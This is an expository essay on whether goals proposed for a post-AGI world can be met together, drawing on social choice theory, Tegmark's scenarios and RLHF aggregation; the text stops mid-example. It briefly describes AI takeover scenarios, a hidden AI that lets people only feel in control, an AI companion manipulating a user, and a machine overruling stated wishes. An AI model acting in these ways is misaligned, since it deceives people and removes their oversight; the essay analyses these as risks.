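# Whether the goals commonly proposed for a world after AGI can be achieved together

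## The proposed goals and what it means for them to conflict

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work humans can do. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in all domains. People who describe a good world after AGI tend to want many ways of life to survive, individuals to stay free, nobody to seize control of the world, humans to go on mattering, and everyone to be rich. Each of these goals is attractive on its own, but they may not all be achievable in the same world.

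The philosopher William MacAskill writes in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) that many of the world's biggest companies are racing to build superintelligence, yet almost no one has set out what should come afterwards. David Duvenaud, who convened a workshop on life after AGI in July 2025, says in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* that nobody has yet proposed an especially plausible path on which the world goes on respecting human interests. One possible reason is that the goals conflict, so anyone who describes a good future in detail has to give something up.

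### Why AGI makes old political questions practical

Philosophers have argued for centuries about liberty and security, and about what the rich owe the poor. Societies have functioned without resolving most of these disputes, partly because certain facts held everywhere: nobody could copy a person, rulers needed workers and soldiers, and even the worst regimes decayed. AGI may change all three of these facts.

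A digital mind is a mind that runs on computers and may have interests that count morally. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2016) points out that such minds might be easy to copy, run at different speeds and live indefinitely. "One person, one vote" works when it takes eighteen years to produce a new voter. If digital minds could vote, one of them could copy itself until the copies, which would share its opinions, outnumbered the humans. The freedom to have as many children as one likes, with state support for children whose parents cannot provide for them, also depends on people reproducing slowly.

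The same paper assumes that cheap machines could replace almost all human labour, including research. Wages have always been more evenly spread than income from capital, so if machines do the work and their owners take the income, then other things being equal, inequality grows. The political effect may matter more. A regime with automated police and surveillance needs less support from its elites or its public, and its members can keep more of the country's output for themselves.

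Tegmark (2017) notes in *Life 3.0* that most past totalitarian states collapsed, but explains why a future one might not. Wolfgang Schmidt, a former lieutenant colonel in the East German secret police, lamented that he could spy on only forty phones at a time, so adding one citizen meant dropping another. Using existing technology, a global state could record every call, email and card payment on Earth and have machines pick out likely dissidents. This danger is an example of lock-in, in which some feature of society becomes practically impossible to change for a very long time.

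Enforcement is also a problem. According to *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a 2026 survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, the mechanisms that make people keep agreements work tolerably well between humans who are rough peers, but huge differences in capability would strain them.

All of this depends on superintelligence being developed. Bostrom and colleagues assumed that it would arrive this century, and told readers who rejected that assumption to treat the paper as an intellectual exercise. MacAskill, writing a decade after the paper's first version, thinks the transition is beginning now.

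### What people have asked for

MacAskill does not describe an ideal society, because every generation has been confident about its utopia and later generations have found it appalling. He looks instead for things that would help a society whatever it turned out to be aiming at. The model is John Rawls's idea of primary goods, which are things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. The equivalents for a whole society in Forethought's list are:

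- material abundance
- scientific knowledge and technological capability
- the ability to coordinate so as to avoid war and other competition that leaves everyone worse off
- the ability to reap gains from trade
- very low levels of catastrophic risk

MacAskill adds further conditions that help a society choose its direction. It should keep a wide variety of futures possible, and cultivate people's ability and motivation to reflect on their values. Better arguments should win out over time in its public debates, and its decision procedures should help people achieve what they value. These arrangements should also be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. He calls a society that meets all of this a viatopia, a waystation from which it can reach a near-best future. The list is provisional, and it already contains a tension, because the arrangements that keep many futures possible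 must themselves be hard to overturn.

Bostrom and colleagues try to stay neutral between ideologies in a different way. They do not ask how much weight a goal deserves. They ask how the prospect of superintelligence should change the weight a person already gives it, whatever that weight is. If someone attaches importance X to economic equality today, the special circumstances should move them to some new value, a function of X, and the paper looks for functions that push people of many persuasions in the same direction. The results fall under four headings:

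- Efficiency: rapid progress towards safe superintelligence and its benefits; techniques that make AI behave as intended; drastic stabilising measures if the world would otherwise suffer a catastrophic failure of coordination; and little turbulence on the way.
- Allocation: some benefit for everybody exposed to the risk; a small share of resources for every value that a small share can satisfy, which the paper calls epsilon-magnanimity; and enough continuity that wealth and power neither concentrate nor change hands more than necessary.
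- Population: no mistreatment of sentient digital minds, and a coordinated policy on creating new beings.
- Process: wisdom and technical understanding among those who decide, the capacity to act quickly and worldwide, and rules that can adapt.

These desiderata are also in tension with each other. The stabilising measures might require that someone be able to set up a singleton, a single decision-maker at the highest level that can prevent threats to its own position. Elsewhere, the same paper favours keeping power widely spread.

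The visions collected in *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* fall into roughly five clusters. In the first, AI makes everybody so much richer, and bargaining so much easier, that people gain more from cooperation than from conflict. This works only if people's desire for more wealth weakens as they get richer and attacking others does not become easy. The second, liberal pluralism, would let diverse groups live by their own values within a framework that stops anyone from imposing a utopia on the rest and lets people leave. The third, which includes MacAskill's proposal, would postpone choosing a long-term goal while people think about it. The fourth, cosmic bargains, is bleaker, with humans accepting a bounded share of the universe and their AI successors taking the rest. In the fifth, preference extrapolation, AI works out what people would want if they knew more and reasoned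 better, and then acts on the answer.

Many of these goals can be combined. For instance, a society could keep its options open under liberal rules, or negotiate a cosmic bargain after a long period of reflection.

Company leaders mostly describe simpler goals. According to the same survey, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind or Elon Musk describe AI going well, they typically point to cures for disease, plentiful energy, better education, less work and general prosperity. Hardly anyone objects to these goals, but they leave open who governs, and achieving them would not make positional goods such as status more plentiful, because one person can gain status only if another loses it.

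### The goals defined

Five goals recur in these lists, though their authors cut them up differently.

Pluralism is the goal that many different values and ways of life persist and that nobody imposes one of them on everyone. Liberal pluralists care mainly about preventing imposition, so they would accept it if everyone freely converged on a single set of values. Someone who values variety for its own sake would object to the loss.

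Individual freedom is the goal that each person decides certain matters in their own life. Bostrom and colleagues argue for it from self-interest. They suggest that most people would rather have guaranteed power over their own life than a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of no power at all. Both options give power over one life on average, so people who prefer the first are averse to gambling with control.

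Stability against takeover is the goal that no person, group or AI can seize lasting control over everyone else. A takeover with good intentions would still violate it. The goal does allow some central authority, such as a world government that people set up by agreement and can still dismiss.

Human relevance is the goal that humans keep real influence over what happens and have things to do that matter. An AI that arranges events so that people merely feel in charge would not meet this goal.

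Abundance is the goal that everyone has far more material resources than they need, so a high average is not enough. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that an income of $40,000 a year for the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018 would cost about $304 trillion. For that to be only 5% of world output, output would have to reach about $6 quadrillion, 50 to 75 times its 2017 level, depending on how one compares currencies. Output per person doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, and at that pace the required six or so doublings would take about two centuries. The economist Robin Hanson, whom they cite, has argued that after human-level machine intelligence a doubling might take a year or even a month.

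Three other goals are often proposed. Fair shares concerns how power and goods are distributed above the minimum that abundance sets. One argument for it, from Bostrom and colleagues, is that a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI still shares its risks, so fairness requires that she also share its benefits. Openness to correction is a society's ability to discover and undo its mistakes, which lock-in destroys. Concern for digital minds is the goal that people do not mistreat AI systems whose interests count morally. This goal can change what the others require. For example, if digital minds count, then "everyone" in the definition of abundance includes them, and there may be a great many of them.

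### Tegmark's twelve scenarios

One way to look for conflicts is to imagine whole worlds and see what is missing from each. The physicist Max Tegmark did this with twelve scenarios in *Life 3.0*, and *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) reproduces them in a sentence or two each. The last column below shows how each scenario compares with the goals just defined.

| Scenario | What happens | Goals lost or in danger |
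|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs, uploaded minds and superintelligences coexist under property rights | Fair shares; abundance for those who own little |
| Benevolent dictator | An AI openly runs society under strict rules, and most people approve | Stability against takeover; human relevance |
| Egalitarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs and uploads coexist without property and with a guaranteed income | Stability against takeover, if somebody builds a superintelligence anyway |
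| Gatekeeper | A superintelligence prevents any other from arising and otherwise interferes as little as it can | Openness to correction; part of the possible abundance |
| Protector god | A hidden AI maximises happiness while people go on feeling in control | Human relevance; stability against takeover |
| Enslaved god | Humans confine a superintelligence and use its wealth and technology for good or ill | Stability against takeover; concern for digital minds |
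| Conquerors | AI takes control and gets rid of humans | All five core goals |
| Descendants | AIs replace humans, who regard them as worthy heirs | Human relevance, and in the end every goal that concerns living humans |
| Zookeeper | An all-powerful AI keeps some humans, who feel like zoo animals | Individual freedom; human relevance; stability against takeover |
| 1984 | A human-led surveillance state bans the research that leads to superintelligence | Individual freedom; pluralism; openness to correction |
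| Reversion | Society returns to pre-technological farming | Abundance; openness to correction |
| Self-destruction | Humanity dies out by other means before building superintelligence | All five core goals |

Tegmark found no consensus among his friends and colleagues about which of these scenarios they wanted, and people who liked one tended to be bothered by some part of it. According to a study guide, SuperSummary's *Life 3.0*, the egalitarian utopia did best in a poll he conducted. That scenario contains no superintelligence, which makes the result a little awkward for anyone who hopes superintelligence will bring about a good world. People who answer such a poll are also unlikely to be representative of the public.

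Polling of the wider public has focused more on the development of AI than on what comes after. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which also published Conn's list, reported that three-quarters of US adults want strong regulation of AI development, with oversight closer to that of medicines than to industry self-regulation. This is evidence that people want safety, but it gives little indication of how much freedom or wealth they would give up to get it.

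A newer collection, Globaia's *How It Could Go*, arranges 26 scenarios by how much control humans keep and how much wellbeing results. In most of them, humans surrender control. That proportion is weak evidence that the goals conflict, because someone choosing scenarios for variety will include many that go wrong in different ways, and no collection can include a good world that nobody has thought of. Showing that two goals conflict requires an argument, and the available arguments support conclusions of very different strength.

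### Four ways for goals to conflict

Some goals contradict each other by definition. Liberal pluralists hold that no agent has the authority to determine values for others, while the centralised form of preference extrapolation gives one AI that authority. No discovery about technology or human nature could reconcile the two, so one side would have to weaken or give up its principle. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* notes, however, that the AI might conclude that most people want a liberal pluralist world. The two camps would then agree about the result, though they would still disagree about who should decide it.

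More often, two goals are consistent as defined, but facts about the world prevent us from achieving both. For example, a multipolar world is one in which several independent powers exist and none can dominate the rest. Whether it can also be safe depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how easy it is to attack compared with defending. Many powers can coexist if defence is easy, but people may reluctantly prefer a singleton (a single dominant power) if one small group can easily destroy everyone. Much disagreement about ideal futures is about facts like this one, so arguing about values will not settle it. Research might settle it, and so might inventions that make defence easier.

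Two goals can be achieved together for a while but not permanently, because someone gains by upsetting the arrangement. An arrangement is an equilibrium if no party gains by changing its own behaviour alone. Bostrom and colleagues worry that countries that protect digital workers could lose business to countries that do not. As an invented example, suppose two countries protect these workers and each earns 3. If one drops its protections, it earns 4 and the other earns 1. If both drop them, each earns 2. Protection and prosperity are compatible here, since both countries can have both. But this arrangement is not an equilibrium, because each country earns more by dropping its protections whatever the other does. Both therefore drop them and earn 2, though both would prefer to earn 3. A penalty of more than 1 for dropping protections would reverse the incentive, provided that someone can impose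 it.

With different numbers, the good arrangement lasts without enforcement. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, the political scientist Morgan MacInnes argued at Duvenaud's workshop that technological competition can push states into cutting protections for their own citizens, and cited historical parallels. Liam Patell of GovAI, a research group on AI governance, responded with a game-theoretic model in which citizens' welfare can survive under certain conditions, such as when only two states compete. Such cases could be counted among the conflicts that depend on the facts, since incentives are facts too. They deserve separate treatment because someone looking at the world at a single moment would see nothing wrong.

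The mildest relation between two goals is a trade-off of degree, where more of one means less of the other and every mixture is possible. Speed and caution in AI development are an example. Faster progress brings cures to people who would otherwise die waiting, but it leaves less time for safety work. Nobody can have the maximum of both, but it is still reasonable to want some of each, and the dispute is about how much of one to give up for the other.

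Wealth softens many trade-offs of this kind. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a planner who cares mostly about people's wish for cheap meat and a little about animals. In a poor economy, the planner allows factory farming. Once the economy has grown enough, discouraging it costs so little that even a slight concern for animals is reason enough to do so. A planner with no concern for animals would never discourage it. The same reasoning fails for power and status, because both remain limited however large the economy becomes.

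### How to read an impossibility theorem

A contradiction among three or more conditions is easy to miss, because any two of them may be compatible. Impossibility theorems reveal such contradictions by proving that no rule can satisfy a given set of conditions in every possible case.

A small one will serve as an example. Two groups, A and B, claim the same holy site, and their claims are equally good in every respect. Someone proposes that a rule for such disputes should meet three conditions:

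1. It always awards the site to exactly one group.
2. It ignores names: if the groups swap claims, the award swaps too.
3. It leaves nothing to chance.

Suppose a rule meets all three conditions and awards the site to A. If the groups swap claims, the condition about names requires the rule to award the site to B. But the two claims are identical, so the swap changes nothing and the rule must still award the site to A. It cannot give the whole site to both. The same contradiction follows if the rule first awards the site to B, so no rule can meet all three conditions.

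This result is strong in one respect. Better technology might remove an engineering or diplomatic difficulty, but even a superintelligent mediator could not find the rule.

The theorem is weak in other respects, because its proof needs a perfect tie. If the rule awards sites to the older claim and one claim is older, all three conditions hold. How much such a theorem matters in practice therefore depends on how often cases of conflict occur, which the proof does not establish.

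The theorem also does not show that the two groups have no acceptable way to live together. Any two of the conditions are compatible. Without the ban on chance, a coin toss can treat the groups alike and pick one of them. Lotteries are the standard way to settle disputes over indivisible things, although *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* includes the complaint that nobody has explained how to set up and enforce one between powerful coalitions. If there need not be a single winner, the groups can use the site on alternate days. If the rule need not be indifferent to names, whichever group is there now can stay, which is unfair but predictable. Somebody loses something under each arrangement. Whether the loss is serious depends on why people wanted the condition, which is a question about values that the theorem does not settle.

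## Pluralism and a single collective choice

Pluralism asks for variety without imposition. Variety alone is not enough, since a thousand cultures could survive under one group's religious law.

Three separate beliefs lead people to pluralism, and they are easy to confuse. One is that people disagree, which would be true even if one side of every dispute were mistaken.

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that liberty, equality, justice, mercy and other basic values have no common measure. Because this is a claim about the values themselves, it applies even to one person, such as a judge torn between justice and mercy. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) infers from Berlin's claim that no consistent utility function, which gives every outcome a single number, can represent human values completely. That conclusion follows only if some pairs of outcomes have no ranking at all. Someone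 with no common measure for liberty and equality might still rank every pair of societies by judgement, and a ranking of finitely many options can always be written as numbers.

Slightly improving one of two options can help show whether a person ranks them equally or has no ranking of them. Suppose someone cannot choose between saving a forest and saving a dying language. If they ranked the two exactly equally, adding one tree to the forest would decide it, but most people would probably still be unable to choose. This suggests that they have no ranking of the two. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest representing human values with partial orders, which can leave such pairs unranked.

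Some people believe diversity is good in itself. They would regret the death of a language even if every speaker had been glad to switch to another.

Each of these beliefs creates a different problem for anyone who wants to give a powerful AI one goal on behalf of everybody. If people disagree, somebody has to combine their views. If some values cannot be compared, even one person's views may not form a ranking that can be combined with other people's. If diversity is good in itself, the AI's makers could tell it to preserve diversity, but they would be imposing this value on people who reject it, such as missionaries who hope everyone will convert.

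### A cycle among three futures

Suppose three people must choose one long-term future for everybody. Ada most wants to preserve Earth much as it is, and her second choice is for humans to spread through space. Ben most wants humans to spread through space, and his second choice is a universe of digital minds. Chloe most wants society to create vast numbers of digital minds, and her second choice is to preserve Earth, because human settlers would use up resources that digital minds might need later.

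| | Ada | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Earth preserved | Human expansion | Digital minds |
| Middle | Human expansion | Digital minds | Earth preserved |
| Worst | Digital minds | Earth preserved | Human expansion |

Ada, Ben and Chloe vote on each pair of futures. Ada and Chloe prefer preserving Earth to expansion, Ada and Ben prefer expansion to digital minds, and Ben and Chloe prefer digital minds to preserving Earth. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences run in a circle, which the Marquis de Condorcet discovered could happen in the eighteenth century. Whichever future the three pick, two of them would prefer the same alternative.

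This lets whoever chairs the meeting get any of the three futures chosen. If the chair puts two of them to a vote and then sets the winner against the third, the third always wins.

Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that the problem gets worse when options vary along two or more dimensions. He assumed that each voter has an ideal point and prefers options closer to it. Unless the ideal points balance in a rare, symmetrical way, some sequence of majority votes leads from any option to any other. The same thing can happen when people vote on shares. Suppose Ada chairs a meeting on how to divide a hundred star systems, which start out split 34 to her project, 33 to Ben's and 33 to Chloe's. She proposes 50, 50 and 0, and Ben votes with her. She then proposes 75, 0 and 25, and Chloe, who now has nothing, votes with her. Finally she proposes 99, 1 and 0, and Ben votes with her because he would otherwise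 get nothing.

Ben and Chloe could stop this by looking ahead, and real legislatures restrict what a chair may propose. But an AI that drafted the proposals and could predict every vote would be an unusually capable chair.

### Arrow's theorem

Majority voting is only one social choice rule, a procedure that turns the preferences of many people into one ranking or decision. The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any such rule could meet a few modest conditions. In the modern form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives, they are:

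- Unrestricted domain: the rule produces a result for every possible combination of individual rankings, including rankings with ties.
- Social ordering: the result always compares every pair of options and is transitive, meaning that if society ranks x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, it ranks x at least as high as z. This excludes cycles.
- The weak Pareto principle: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, society ranks x above y.
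- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences society follows in every case, whatever everybody else prefers.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how society ranks x against y depends only on how individuals rank x against y, and not on where they put some third option.

Arrow proved that with a finite number of people and at least three options, no rule meets all five conditions.

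A common proof uses the idea of a decisive group. A group is decisive if, for every pair of options, society ranks one above the other whenever all the group's members do. The proof first shows that a group with even a little power over one pair is decisive over all pairs. It then shows that any decisive group can be narrowed to a single person who is decisive alone.

The spreading step extends a group's power over one pair of goals to every pair. Suppose a group gets its way on preserving Earth over expansion when everyone outside it disagrees. Now suppose its members rank Earth first, expansion second and digital minds last, while everyone else puts expansion first. Society ranks Earth above expansion because the group gets its way, and expansion above digital minds because everybody agrees on that. By transitivity, it ranks Earth above digital minds. The outsiders may rank Earth and digital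 minds either way, and by independence, society's ranking of that pair depends only on how people rank those two goals. The group therefore gets its way on Earth over digital minds whatever outsiders think. Similar arguments cover the other pairs.

Next, the cutting down. By the Pareto principle, everyone together forms a decisive group. Take any decisive group with at least two members and split it in two. Give one part Ada's ranking and the other part Ben's, and give everyone outside the group Chloe's. Both parts prefer expansion to digital minds, so society does too. There are now two possibilities:

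1. Society ranks Earth above digital minds. Only Ada's part wants this, so Ada's part has got its way against everyone else, and by the spreading step it is decisive on its own.
2. Society ranks digital minds at least as high as Earth. Since expansion is above digital minds, it is also above Earth. Only Ben's part wants this, so Ben's part is decisive on its own.

Either way, a smaller group is decisive. Repeating the split eventually leaves a group of one, and that person is a dictator.

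Arrow's theorem, like the small theorem about the holy site, does not show how often problems arise. If each of three voters is equally likely to hold any of the six rankings of three options without ties, majority voting produces a cycle in only 12 of 216 cases, or about 6%. Rules that never produce cycles violate another of Arrow's conditions, usually independence.

One such rule is the Borda count, which gives each option points for its place in each person's ranking. In a Stanford Encyclopedia example with four options, first place earns four points and last place earns one. One voter ranks them A, B, C, D and two voters rank them B, A, C, D, so B beats A by 11 points to 10. If the first voter dishonestly ranks B last, B drops to 9 points and A wins. When critics pointed out this weakness, Borda is said to have replied that his scheme was for honest people.

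Other rules have the same weakness. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 studied rules that pick one winner from people's rankings without using chance, where people may hold any ranking and at least three options can win. They showed that under every such rule, either one person always gets their favourite among the possible winners, or somebody can sometimes gain by misreporting their ranking. A machine that read preferences directly from brains could prevent lying, but Arrow's theorem would still apply because it already assumes honest rankings.

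### Four ways out, and what they cost

Duncan Black showed in 1948 that when an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences, majority voting never cycles and the median voter's favourite wins. Preferences would be single-peaked if, for example, the only question were how much of space to settle, and everyone liked amounts less the further they were from their own favourite. Preferences over the three futures are not single-peaked, because each future is somebody's worst. With single-peaked preferences, the middle of three options on a line is never anybody's worst. Morreau (2014), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, leaves checking this as an exercise for the reader.

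There is some evidence that deliberation moves people towards single-peaked preferences. For this to happen, they must largely agree on what the question is, even if they disagree on the answer. Deep moral disagreement is often about the question itself. For example, Ben may see a choice about how far humanity should spread, where Chloe sees one about who should exist.

A more popular escape is to measure how strongly people care. Arrow admitted only rankings, because he saw no sense in adding one person's utility to another's. Suppose that we can put numbers on the three futures after all:

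| | Earth preserved | Human expansion | Digital minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Chloe | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 13 | 19 | 12 |

The cycle disappears and expansion wins, largely because Ada hardly minds it. John Harsanyi's aggregation theorem of 1955 is a famous argument for adding up in this way. It assumes that each individual, and society as a whole, chooses between gambles as if maximising the average value of some utility. It also assumes that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is. It follows that society's utility must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities.

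The theorem does not supply the weights. If Chloe insists that she cares three times as strongly as her numbers suggest, and the others accept this, digital minds win with 32 points, against 19 for each of the other futures. Amartya Sen proved that knowing the strength of each person's preferences is not enough to avoid the impossibility result. We must also be able to compare those strengths between people, and everyone has a reason to exaggerate. Asking people for grades such as "good" or "terrible" and ranking options by their middle grade requires less precise comparisons, but it still fails if people mean very different things by "good". Anyone who accepts Berlin's claim will object to the whole procedure, because adding up scores requires an exchange rate between values that he thought had none.

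Another way out is to choose by lottery. A maximal lottery assigns probabilities to the options so that no other lottery would beat it in an average majority vote. In the example, it gives each future a one-in-three chance. If one option beats every other, it gets all the probability. A cruder method, random dictatorship, picks a person at random and does what they want. Nobody can gain by lying about their preferences, and the method respects unanimous wishes. But if 1% of people want to force their religion on the world, they have a 1% chance of doing so. A lottery can treat people fairly before the draw and still let the winner impose on everyone else afterwards, which pluralism forbids. This matters less for a chatbot that answers millions of questions, because different views will win on different occasions, but humanity may get only one draw for its long-term future.

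The last of the four is to give up on a complete ranking. Society could rank x above y only when everyone does, and otherwise leave the pair unranked. Ada, Ben and Chloe do not all agree about any pair, so this rule leaves all three futures unranked. Spizzirri objects that a machine with several unranked options must still do something, and that it will then use hidden weights, choose arbitrarily or ask a human. Requiring agreement before anything changes would also favour Ada, because Earth would stay as it is, which is the future she prefers.

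### How AI training already combines people's views

When developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard training method, they combine the judgements of people who disagree. Annotators see two answers to a prompt and pick the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, which scores answers so that the gap between two scores predicts how often people prefer one to the other. They train the language model to produce answers with high scores. If annotators disagree only because of random mistakes, the scores recover the preferences they share. But when their values differ, the fitting procedure combines their preferences by a rule that nobody deliberately chose.

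Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this rule is Borda count when comparisons are unlimited and the reward model can give each answer any score. The model's scores then rank answers by their Borda score, which here is the probability that a random annotator prefers the answer to a randomly drawn alternative.

Under Borda counting, adding an option can change which of the existing options wins. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with colours. Three people out of five prefer blue to red, so blue wins. When green is added, those three rank blue first, then red, then green, and the other two rank red first, then green, then blue. Borda counting scores each colour by the number of pairwise comparisons it wins, which gives red 7, blue 6 and green 2. Red now wins,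 although nobody has changed their mind about red and blue.

Green sits directly below red in every ranking, just as a slightly clumsy paraphrase of the red answer would. Language models generate many paraphrases, so the scores can depend on how many versions of an answer happen to be in the pool. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives less weight to answers that resemble many others. Someone must still decide how to measure similarity, which would be contentious if the options were futures. For example, people would disagree about whether a galaxy of settlers under strict religious law is a variant of human expansion or a different future.

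A reward model can also get a preference wrong when all annotators share it. In practice, the model must score answers that nobody has compared, so it cannot choose each score separately. Ge and colleagues, whose proof the survey reports, studied a simplified model in which scores are a linear function of an answer's features. They showed that this model can rank an answer above one that every annotator prefers. This can happen because one set of parameters has to fit all the comparisons at once, and the best overall fit can get a comparison wrong even when everyone agrees on it. The proof does not show that such cases are common.

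Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose replacing the rule with maximal lotteries and prove that an existing technique, Nash learning from human feedback, approximates them. The technique trains a model against versions of itself, aiming for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat more than half the time. In their experiments, it followed majority preferences and handled cyclic preferences better than standard training. According to Halpern and colleagues, no method that uses only anonymous comparisons can guarantee a noticeably smaller worst-case loss of total welfare than this approach. Near-duplicate answers can still change the result unless they are exact copies.

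*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes a model by its effects on each person's welfare. Developers could then maximise total welfare while capping the harm to any individual or group, which gives minorities a protection that maximising the total alone does not. They could also let people vote separately on each decision the model will face. People would gain nothing by exaggerating how strongly they feel, because a vote records only which side they are on. This method avoids the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem because every choice is between two options and people's utilities are assumed to add up across decisions. However, the results of separate votes can be inconsistent with each other. If people voted on each pairing of Ada's, Ben's and Chloe's futures, the majority votes would bring back the cycle.

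A better rule helps only if models follow it consistently. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested nine leading models on three simulated dilemmas, including whether to intervene in a chemical spill without a manager's approval. Rewording a scenario without changing any morally relevant fact shifted how often a model took a given action by up to 99 percentage points. No model behaved coherently across all three dilemmas.

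### Coherent extrapolated volition

These methods take people's preferences as they are. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligence should instead start from what people would want after better thinking. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in a sense Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky extends this to humanity, proposing that the machine work out what we would wish for if we knew more, thought faster, were more like the people we want to be, and had "grown up farther together".

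The machine should act only where the resulting wishes agree. A strong and clear preference held by 10% of people might counter a weak and confused one held by 60%, so agreement does not mean a majority. Steering the world into one narrow future requires more agreement than preventing one. Where humanity's course is still unpredictable, the machine should leave options open. If our wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt should fail visibly and safely. In the same essay, Yudkowsky also worried that rules requiring compromise might make it too hard to replace the programmers' first design with a better one, and suggested that the rules about agreement might not belong in the initial design.

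The proposal combines several ways around Arrow's theorem. It relies on reflection, which may bring people's preferences closer together, and it also compares the strength of those preferences and leaves many options unranked. But if Ada, Ben and Chloe kept their rankings after perfect reflection, the cycle would remain.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy ...*, doubt that reflection would help enough. They argue that much thinking about AI alignment relies on an "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the assumption that ideally rational people with enough time and information would eventually agree. They compare it to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but consistent geometry, and argue that a theory of AI safety can likewise do without the axiom. They also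 cite studies of disagreements that persist despite more education, information and time to think.

That evidence is weaker than it looks, because nobody in those studies came close to the reflection that Yudkowsky imagines. For the same reason, he has no evidence that such reflection would produce agreement. His proposal does not require complete agreement, and he thought it quite unlikely that everyone could find a single grand theory of morality. People might also converge on toleration while keeping their values. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), which is critical of the proposal, recounts a story in which fundamentalists and an atheist accept each other's arguments and stop trying to impose their moralities.

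The stronger objection from Leibo and colleagues is that extrapolation gives a machine the authority to overrule what people actually say on the ground that they would think differently if they were wiser. People who reject the machine's picture of wisdom have no standing to complain. The result may also depend on whose idea of "wiser" the programmers start with, as Yudkowsky acknowledged. As a partial remedy, *Position* (2026) suggests requiring AI to remain honest and follow predictable rules even if idealised humanity would approve of a benevolent deception. These requirements limit how a machine may act on an extrapolated wish, but somebody still has to choose them.

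### Not making one choice

The most direct response is to stop looking for one goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that many AI systems serve different purposes, each under norms that the people it affects have agreed on. Leibo and colleagues want communities to shape the systems they use, and authority to be divided among several overlapping centres. They point out that societies already hold together without shared values, through courts, legislatures, property rules and habits of compromise. People may obey a ruling they dislike because they accept the court's authority, or only because resisting would leave them worse off.

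The best reply to Arrow's theorem on behalf of pluralism is that pluralists never needed to rank whole futures. The theorem rules out only a method of ranking them that meets all five conditions. If Ada, Ben and Chloe can split the available resources, they may not have to choose between their futures. Even a preference that everyone shares need not settle every question, since Sen showed that the Pareto principle, which requires following such preferences, can conflict with a person's authority over their own life.

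People give up the ability to pursue any single goal with everything they have, and they still need common rules. Leibo and colleagues accept that coexistence depends on shared procedures and on widespread condemnation of extreme acts such as war crimes. A vote on those rules can cycle like any other vote, but there are fewer rules to vote on, and people with different aims can often accept the same ones. The amount of conflict that remains depends on how many questions a society has to settle for everyone. Some questions cannot be settled separately in each territory. If Ada believes that digital minds would suffer terribly, she will object to Chloe creating them in a distant galaxy as much as next door.

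## Individual freedom and what everyone prefers

A society that avoids collective choices where it can will leave many decisions to individuals. Economists use the term "protected sphere" for the matters that are a person's own to decide. Suzumura (2007), in *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures*, defines the sphere as a set of pairs of outcomes. If a pair is in someone's sphere, that person gets their way between the two, whatever everyone else prefers. The two outcomes normally differ only in something private, such as whether the person sleeps on their back or their belly.

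Having many options is different from having rights. Pattanaik and Xu (2006), in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*, point out that warlords in a region torn by fighting are often free to kill people, although nobody has a duty to let them. Someone may also have the right to travel abroad but be too poor to go. AGI could widen the gap between rights and options, since a dictator with superintelligent machines could give people far more options than anyone has today and still be able to take any of them away.

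People can have rights and options and still be unfree if somebody else has shaped what they want. If an AI companion manipulates a lonely user into getting a brain implant, the user makes the final decision, but that decision is hardly their own.

### Sen's theorem

Letting people decide private matters seems harmless to everyone else. Amartya Sen proved that it can nevertheless conflict with the Pareto principle. The theorem in Sen (1970), *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, has three conditions:

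- Unrestricted domain: the rule for choosing outcomes works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- The Pareto principle: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, society does not choose y when x is available.
- Minimal liberalism: at least two people are each decisive over at least one pair of outcomes. Whichever of the two outcomes such a person prefers, society does not choose the other one when both are available.

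No rule meets all three of Sen's conditions. Arrow's theorem assumes that society has a complete and transitive ranking, but Sen assumed only that society can always choose a best option from those available. He required at least two decisive people because a dictatorship would meet a requirement for only one.

Sen's example concerns a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes, and two people called Prude and Lewd. Parikh (2025), in *A Model for the Capability Approach*, retells it. Prude would most like nobody to read the book, but would rather read it in disgust than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but would enjoy it even more if Prude had to. Each possible outcome then runs into an objection:

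1. Prude reads it. Prude would rather nobody did, and what Prude reads is up to Prude.
2. Nobody reads it. Lewd would rather read it, and what Lewd reads is up to Lewd.
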